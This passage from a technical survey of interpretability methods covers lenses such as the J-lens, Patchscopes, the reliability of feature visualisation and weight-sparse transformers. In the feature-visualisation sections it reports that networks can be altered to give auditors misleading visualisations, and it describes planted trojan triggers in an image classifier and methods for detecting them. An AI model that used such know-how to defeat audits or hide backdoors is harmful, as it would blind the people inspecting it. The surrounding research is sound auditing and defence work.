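
The problem also occurs in language models that reuse weights. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examines a model that passes its state through the same four blocks many times. It compares the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs the state through the model's closing layers before unembedding it. Around the fourth block, the share of numbers among the decoded tokens fell with the logit lens and rose with the coda lens. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about when the model works with numbers, depending on which lens they used.

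### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the residual stream's patterns of variation differ more between layers that are further apart. Their tuned lens therefore learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, and replaces the residual stream h with Ah + b before unembedding it. Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while leaving the model unchanged.

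"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" found that the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. The paper also tested whether the tuned lens and the model depend on the same information. In one layer of Pythia 410M, it identified the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then measured how much removing each one changed the model's output. The sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

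A decoder trained to predict the final output can show information that a layer does not yet contain. Suppose a layer encodes that a question is about Mars, and later layers will look up the planet's colour. A tuned lens can learn that Mars usually leads to "red" and show "red" before those layers have retrieved it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens for this reason. The paper aims to measure how close each layer is to a readable answer, whereas the tuned lens would have shown what the state would become after more processing.

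### Patchscopes

Both lenses give only a ranking of single tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead inserts the activation into a second run of the model, on a prompt designed to make the model describe it. The prompt might list several names with short descriptions and end with a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the researchers replace the placeholder's residual stream with the activation under study, then let the model continue writing. This requires no training, though a learned linear map may be needed to translate an activation from a different model.

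They used this to follow how Vicuna 13B, a chat model from 2023, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". Activations at the last token of the name gave "Country in the United Kingdom" in layers 1 and 2, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself in layer 6. The model therefore seemed to represent only "Wales" at first and to take in the rest of the name gradually over the early layers.

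The description from layer 6 also included the years of Diana's birth and death. The original prompt contained only the name, so the years came from the model's knowledge. We cannot tell from the text whether layer 6 had already retrieved them or whether the layers after the patch added them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Moving the activation to a new prompt ensures that nothing else from the original prompt can leak into the answer, but the method has no check on the text like the rerun in InversionView. Other researchers have since trained models specifically to describe activations.

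For predicting the next token, the prompt repeated random words, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the activation represents. From layer 10 onwards, this method beat both lenses on all four models tested. In the first ten layers, all the methods did poorly.

Patchscopes also tests whether the activation for a subject contains facts about it, such as a country's currency. On GPT-J, the method beat a trained probe on six of twelve kinds of fact and lost clearly on one. For currencies, it scored 51.0% and the probe scored 17.7%. However, a Patchscopes answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced the right word within 20 tokens, while the probe had one guess. Patchscopes did worse mainly on activations from late layers, where the state has shifted towards predicting the next token and the fact may be harder to extract.

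### The J-lens

Researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Its purpose is to show the concepts a model is working with before they affect the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final layer's residual stream, at the same token and all later ones. A table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers, is a Jacobian matrix. They average it over token positions and 1,000 passages of text:

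J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the chosen layer's residual stream at token t. The J-lens reads an activation by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's usual normalisation and unembedding. The output is again a ranked list of tokens. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. The J-lens calculates its matrix from the model's gradients, so unlike the tuned lens, it isn't trained to match the model's predictions.

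For example, suppose m is the strength of "Mars" in a middle layer, and it is 1 in one context out of twenty and 0 in the others. Later layers pass m on unchanged as the score for "Mars" and calculate ReLU(10m − 5) as the score for "red". When m is 1, the final scores are 1 for "Mars" and 5 for "red". A tuned lens can match every output exactly by multiplying m by 1 for "Mars" and by 5 for "red", so it ranks "red" higher. The gradient of the "red" score is 10 when m is 1 and 0 when m is 0, which averages to 0.5 over the twenty contexts, so when m is 1 the J-lens scores "Mars" at 1 and "red" at 0.5.

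*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, similarly explains that a tiny change to the activation doesn't trigger the later steps that would normally follow from thinking about a concept. The advantage depends on how activations vary, though. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the average Jacobian coincides with a least-squares fit when the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, but in the example m takes only two values.

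Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much like the example when given a two-step question with Mars as the unspoken intermediate and "red" as the answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively deeper layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before about 58%, but showed Mars and red in the upper layers. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens identified those concepts most reliably, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets.

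The J-lens corrects for changes of format between layers, but each layer has a single matrix, an average of Jacobians, that is used for every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that each Jacobian is accurate only near the activation where it was calculated. The average can therefore misread a concept that the model uses in an unusual way.

### Swapping one concept for another

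The J-lens finds a direction for each token at each layer. To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of two of them an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping the amounts for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt.

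On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Applying the same swap to different questions, for example changing France to China in questions about capitals, languages and continents, worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was only weakly active, and number words did especially badly.

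A swap could succeed without two-step reasoning if the directions for "France" and "Paris" both contain a general French component, because changing France to China would then also change Paris to Beijing directly. In that case, swapping the answers should work at the same layers as swapping the intermediate concepts. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which supports a separate step. The invited review replicated several of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

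Another experiment asked whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space as all the activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. They then derived directions for concepts by another method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

| What they swapped | Model names the new concept (in its top five tokens) | Model gives the new answer to a two-step question (first choice) |
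|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space was only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. The second test's result is stronger evidence because the model never has to output the intermediate concept, whereas the first is less surprising given that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The part outside the J-space still changed 28% of the answers, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values. Most of this effect therefore seems to come from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

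A token's high J-lens rank does not show that it belongs to this small combination. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between a token's J-lens rank and its share of the combination, and that share was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations.

### Where the J-lens fails

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens the worst of the three lenses at predicting the output, but do not consider this a defect. However, the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The author, a self-described beginner, did not test whether the J-lens finds unspoken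 intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the results leave open whether the J-lens is useful on small models.

Even in large models, the J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The list also does not show how concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear without any sign of which belongs to which. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the J-lens fails to read them.

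Some information that the model uses does not appear in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of similar length. It broke its new lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

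## How far feature visualisations can be trusted

A feature visualisation can support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the image activates the unit, that the unit responds to the same thing in ordinary data, and that someone who has seen the image can predict how the unit will respond to new inputs.

### Whether the image excites the unit

Anyone who has the network can check how strongly a feature visualisation activates its target unit by running the image through the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) observes that this activation is usually much higher than any that natural images produce.

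Even so, a network may assign an image that excites one class unit to a different class. Görgün and colleagues fed class visualisations back into the networks they came from. ResNet50 assigned 29% of MACO's images and 21% of the Fourier method's images to the intended class. For DenseNet121, the figures were 9% and 16%. Both networks assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class. The search raises the intended class's logit, but the same image can raise another logit further. The settings probably matter too, since Fel and colleagues had much better results when they used MACO to visualise a related network at a higher resolution and showed the images to other classifiers.

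The highest activation a search can reach is also a poor guide to how active a unit normally is. Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied an SAE feature of Stable Diffusion whose activity peaks at three stages of the denoising process. The search reached its highest activation, 6.7, at the peak where the feature was least often among the most active features. It reached 3.4 and 1.8 at the other two. At two of the three peaks, the search consistently produced a human figure, and the dataset images that excited the feature also contained human figures. At the other, it produced only plain images like its starting image.

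### Whether the unit responds to the same thing in ordinary images

Suppose a unit computes 5a + b, where a measures a fine texture and b measures fur, and a never exceeds 0.01 in photographs. If a and b can both reach 1 in a synthetic image, the texture supplies 5 of the maximum activation of 6, so the visualisation will mostly show texture. In photographs the texture supplies at most 0.05, so the unit in practice detects fur.

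Geirhos and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in an unmodified Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They used the Fourier method to visualise the class units in the last layer, because there is no doubt what those units should detect. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do, such as units that respond to paws.

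For each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations from weakest to strongest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then rescaled the result so that it could be read against two baselines:

score = (r_v − r_d) / (r_s − r_d)

Here r_v is the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_s is the correlation between different photographs of the same class, and r_d is the correlation between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if r_v is 0.35, r_s is 0.5 and r_d is 0.3, the score is 0.25.

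The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour. But they would expect agreement in layers that earlier work had described as responding to parts of objects, and the low scores extend into those layers.

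They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. A test of one method on the last layer of one network is too narrow to establish this. The score also compares whole layers, including units that have no influence on the class unit, so a visualisation of a cat would lose some similarity just for leaving out the sofa or lawn behind a typical cat. A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right, since two images can produce similar activations while different units drive the output. The test is most useful as a minimum requirement for new methods.

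Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. An outside auditor therefore cannot safely rely on the visualisations as evidence.

### Predicting a function from its maximum

To find out whether a better search could remove the problem, Geirhos and colleagues studied what even a perfect visualisation could guarantee. They treated a unit as a function f that takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the exact inputs where f is highest and lowest, together with both activations. The user then predicts f(x) for every other input x, using any rule they like. The error is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations across all inputs.

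Predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks, because for any network and any rule, there is another network with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

Two functions of a single input show why:

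f(x) = x/9 + (80/9) × ReLU(x − 0.9)

g(x) = 9x − (80/9) × ReLU(x − 0.1)

Both f and g rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation is the same for both. But f stays low until x reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply, while g rises steeply at once and then levels off. At x = 0.5, f is about 0.06 and g is about 0.94. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.44 in either case, and any other prediction is worse for one of the two. Sharper bends would bring this error as close to 0.5 as we like. The user can't even tell whether the activation at x = 0.5 is nearer the maximum or the minimum. A further theorem shows that visualisation also fails at this easier task for the same classes of function.

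Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its value, at least approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (never changes direction) | No | No |
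| It is convex (never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is never steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is affine (straight throughout), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions f and g are both piecewise affine and monotonic, so neither property distinguishes them. Convexity would rule out g but not f, and at best it reduces the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. A limit on steepness helps because the activation can't fall far within a short distance of the maximum. If the user knew the slope never exceeded 1, the only function that could get from 0 to 1 would be the straight line.

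Two points are enough to determine a linear function of one input, but not of two. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2 both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The position of the maximum shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

These theorems are about guarantees. A "No" in the table means that almost every function has a counterpart with the same visualisation for which the user's rule would fail. Some predictions may still be right, because the counterpart might be a network that ordinary training would hardly ever produce, and the input where the rule fails might be static that nobody would give the network. People may therefore still make good predictions about photographs, but experiments are needed to test this.

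A method that showed inputs at many levels of activation could also narrow down the possibilities, but a few strongly activating photographs are not enough. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two piecewise linear functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave very differently near them, so their argument applies to natural images too. Such photographs pass the path-similarity test, but only because they are already natural.

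### Whether people can predict a unit's behaviour

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. Several experiments have measured something close to this for feature visualisation.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strongly activating one. To help them choose, the study also showed them reference images for the channel's highest and lowest activations, which were either synthetic images from the Fourier method or other photographs. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a follow-up.

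Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the visualisations improved it by about 30 percentage points. But photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, raised accuracy to 92%. People were also more confident with photographs and, when they were right, answered almost four seconds faster. With a single reference image instead of a full set, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

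Participants' inexperience and the choice of channels do not seem to explain these results. In the follow-up, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. In the main experiment, channels that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The task favours photographs, though, because the references and the correct answer are both photographs that strongly excite the same channel. A participant can match them by general resemblance without knowing which part of the picture matters. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show dogs' noses and ears. Supporters of feature visualisation had argued that synthetic images are better because they separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it.

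Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit detects eyes should choose the copy with the eyes uncovered. The researchers ran five versions of the task, with 50 online participants each:

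| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred outside the most important area | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The visualisations now added only 7 percentage points, and synthetic images had no advantage over photographs. The 60% without references is above chance because people can often guess that the main object matters. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gives 63%, as does choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. Two of the researchers did the whole task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so inattentive participants don't explain the result.

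Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. One unit seemed to respond to yellow and black, and both its references and the test images made this fairly obvious. For other units, participants performed near chance with every kind of reference. Participants also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not always isolate the part of the image that drove the unit, which limits how precisely the experiment can test causal understanding.

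All of this concerned GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to the task with two different photographs and extended it to nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network on which the researchers compared the two. With synthetic images, accuracy tended to be lower for networks that were better at classifying.

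One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. This training should reduce the ways the search can raise the activation with noise, and synthetic images were considerably more helpful for this network than for the ordinary ResNet-50, though still much less helpful than photographs.

Most worryingly, people did much worse when the researchers chose slightly less extreme test photographs. Until then, the two photographs had been those with the most extreme activations in all of ImageNet. When the researchers took them from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead, accuracy with synthetic references dropped almost to chance in both networks they tested, and accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply. Most units had a single, smoothly tapering distribution of activations, so there was no sign that the less extreme photographs belonged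 to a separate kind of response. People had learned what the images that activate a unit most strongly look like, but this told them little about images that activate it even slightly less. The functions f and g illustrate the same difficulty.

These experiments studied single units, many of which are probably polysemantic. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests repeating such tests with meaningful directions instead. Large-scale testing is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data to help others develop automatic measures that agree with human judgements.

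### Searching for a planted feature

In the human prediction experiments, the right answers come from the network's own activations, but nobody can say what each unit detects. Researchers can create a case where the answer is known by training a network to make a specific mistake. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve such mistakes, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. For example, the network learned to classify pictures containing a fork, the trigger, as "cicada". Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, and four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur.

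Synthesis should have an advantage on this task, because a collection of photographs can reveal a trigger only if some of them contain it. The researchers tried nine methods and kept each method's ten best images for every trigger. For each method, a different group of 100 people used the images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No method averaged more than 50%. Visualisations from the Fourier method showed no convincing sign of success. One of the best methods also maximised the class unit's activation, but it produced the image with a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. The objective was the same, so the difference between failure and partial success came from how the image was represented. Visualising ten inner units that contributed strongly to the class worked less well than visualising the class unit.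 Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many units together, and that pictures of individual units add distracting details.

Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any method, even though the network had learned them well. Styles caused the planted mistake in 82% to 100% of test images, compared with 31% to 43% for the natural objects. A style has no outline or location, which may make it hard for a search to depict and for a person to name.

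A competition the following year used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry beat the earlier record of 49%, and that two of the five entries named all four further secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of those two trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the mistake. The other ranked words by how strongly the corresponding concepts affected a class, and looked for ones that mattered to the altered network but not to an ordinary one; this method produced no images. A clean network for comparison is a considerable advantage that someone investigating an unknown fault may not have.

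Prototype Generation, an entry that used activation maximisation with only weak constraints on the image, found three of the four triggers. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, noticed that when they maximised the class logit, the class's ordinary features tended to obscure the trigger. Activation maximisation has this weakness in general, because a feature that raises the activation only moderately may never appear in the image. Tagade and Rumbelow switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but ordinary features still dominated many of their images.

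Between them, the two studies found methods that helped people identify every patch and every natural object. This is better evidence that synthesis can be useful than any of the prediction experiments provide. But it doesn't show that the methods would find real faults. Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, the studies used only a few, and choosing from eight options is much easier than thinking of the answer unaided.

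### Making visualisations more reliable

Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means. Carter and colleagues did this when baseball stitching in their activation atlas gave them an idea, which they tested on real photographs. The theorems don't prevent this use, because the evidence comes from the photographs, not the visualisation.

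Another response is to constrain the images better. Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-photograph task with 174 participants, using class units from two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Participants who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw images from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualisations. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. The experiment did not include photographs as references, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

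More recent evaluations have mostly tested whether people can recognise what an image shows. Görgün and colleagues had 58 participants rate how well visualisations matched a class name or a set of strongly activating photographs, and then describe other visualisations in their own words. VITAL did best on all of these tasks and on an additional test where participants chose between options. Participants' descriptions of even its least successful images were fairly close to the correct class. But VITAL uses reference photographs, which gives it an advantage in these tasks, as it did when CLIP was used to evaluate the images. For the same reason, a good score on the path-similarity test would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that did not use the photographs. The ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected in 2026 did not test prediction either.

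Researchers disagree about how strongly to constrain the images. Strong constraints make images easier to recognise, but may hide unnatural behaviour in the network. Tagade and Rumbelow chose weak constraints to avoid sensible-looking details that the network had not learned. Fel and colleagues constrain the image more, but they also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. Casper and colleagues found that combining the images from all nine of their methods gave the highest accuracy, though not by a statistically significant margin. They recommend using several methods with different constraints.

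Many researchers also show synthetic images alongside photographs. This could help, since photographs show what normally excites a unit and synthesis can reveal features that the collection lacks. In the experiment with covered photographs, however, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than either kind alone. A mixture may be more useful for noticing when the two kinds of image show different things, which means that at least one of them gives an incomplete account.

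The remaining option is to change the network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that scale will not produce interpretability and that designers must aim for it explicitly. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building in structure, such as units that behave more linearly, so that a visualisation reveals more about the rest of the function. Sparse connections are a different kind of structure that reduces the number of inputs each unit depends on. Sparsity alone would not provide a guarantee, since f and g have only one input each.

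## Whether sparse networks are easier to read

Suppose a neuron in an image network computes ReLU(x1 + x2), where x1 measures how clearly a cat's face appears and x2 measures how clearly the front of a car appears. Both values lie between 0 and 1, and no image in the data contains both features. Activation maximisation returns (1, 1), an image containing both, with an activation of 2. On real images the activation never exceeds 1, and the images that reach 1 fall into two groups, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

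This neuron is polysemantic, like the GoogLeNet unit whose visualisations showed cats, foxes and cars. Running the search from many starting points doesn't separate the two causes, because x1 + x2 rises towards (1, 1) from all of them. A perfect prior would exclude images with both a cat and a car, leaving (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the best inputs, but a single search would still find only one of them.

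Inversion has a similar problem. If half the real inputs that produce an activation of 0.7 are (0.7, 0) and the other half are (0, 0.7), a decoder that averages them returns (0.35, 0.35), which is never a real input.

### Why a network might mix unrelated features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features fit into two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

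A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can recover each feature's value by taking the dot product with its direction and applying a ReLU. When only A is present, the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, so the ReLU gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When A and B occur together, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and the outputs for both are 0.5 instead of 1. When all three occur together, they cancel out and all three outputs are 0.

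The alternative is to give A and B one number each and drop C. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, dropping C gives an average squared error of 0.01. Superposition reduces this to about 0.00015, because two or more features coincide in only 0.03% of inputs. But if each feature is present in half of inputs, dropping C gives an error of 0.5 and superposition gives 0.56. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a more extreme case, in which Anthropic trained a small network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

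A neuron that activates rarely can respond to unrelated things. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, is inactive on most images but responds to both cats and cars. Encouraging sparse activations may still make neurons easier to interpret. In a 2022 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers report that a different activation function increased the share of neurons that seem to match human concepts.

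Sparse weights directly limit how many inputs a neuron can mix. A neuron with five non-zero input weights can combine at most five, although each of those may already be a mixture. Sparse weights also make the individual coordinates of the residual stream, known as channels, special in a way they aren't in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights non-zero.

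### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI put this idea into practice. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

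They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. Their pruning method learns which nodes to keep, where a node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a channel of the residual stream. It freezes every other node at its average activation over the training text, a procedure called mean ablation. The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them, called edges, form a circuit.

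At a similar training loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. They were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, since the model still succeeded with everything else frozen, and removing just the circuit severely damaged performance.

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

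1. At the opening mark, a "detector" neuron in the first MLP block is positive for both single and double marks.
2. A "type" neuron in the same block is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In layer 10, an attention head at the end of the string attends to tokens where the detector is positive, and so finds the opening mark.
4. The head copies the type neuron's value from there to the last token, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

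Activation maximisation on the detector neuron could return either single or double quotation marks, and a viewer who saw only double marks would confuse the detector with the type neuron. The connections distinguish the two, because the detector determines where the attention head attends and the type neuron determines what it copies. These two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning throughout the training text.

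### Using a circuit to construct inputs

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The method's weakness is that the average also depends on the number of tokens. If the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, the same as one among 20.

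Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict the model's mistakes. They expected an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list to raise the average, and it made the model close the list with two brackets. They expected a long nested list to dilute the signal, and the model closed such lists with only one bracket. The full model also made this second mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore passed a test on new data, and the researchers found unusual inputs with a known effect without a search.

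The two circuits were among three the researchers chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The third tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and the researchers could explain only part of it. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 edges to the rest of the model, so the circuit would have been hard to find for anyone who didn't know the task in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

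Mean ablation is also an imperfect test of whether a circuit shows how the whole model works, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. With the other nodes frozen, the circuit may compute the right answer in a way that the full model does not rely on. The bracket mistakes are stronger evidence of how the whole model works, because the unpruned model made them.

### What sparsity costs

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both. But Gao and colleagues struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they expect such models will probably never match the efficiency of dense ones.

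They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's type channel to the value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A similar edit, intended to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models, but they suggest that a sparse model can help explain a dense one.

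### Describing single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to describe when a weight matters across all of a model's training text. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these tokens and the surrounding text to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python conditions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

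A good condition should be true where the weight matters and false where it doesn't. To test this, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the condition holds, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_condition − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

where each L is the model's loss. If the loss is normally 2.3400, rises to 2.3410 without the weight, and falls back to 2.3401 when they restore it under the condition, the recovery is 0.9. They then restored the weight only where the condition is false, which should recover very little. A description passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the condition held for no more than half of all tokens.

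The descriptions might still fit only the text that Gemini had seen, so the researchers tested them on new text from the same source. For the strictest test, they used ten further samples and required the average score to pass reliably:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
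| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these figures are shares of the non-zero weights that the researchers sampled. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model did about six times better on the strictest test. The gap would have looked much smaller without new text. In Pythia, only about half of the variation in scores came from real differences between weights, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models.

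Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a clear role that the method can't express, because most of the conditions checked only a few neighbouring tokens and none tracked, for example, whether a token was inside an open string. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order. The descriptions also show only when a weight matters, not what it does.

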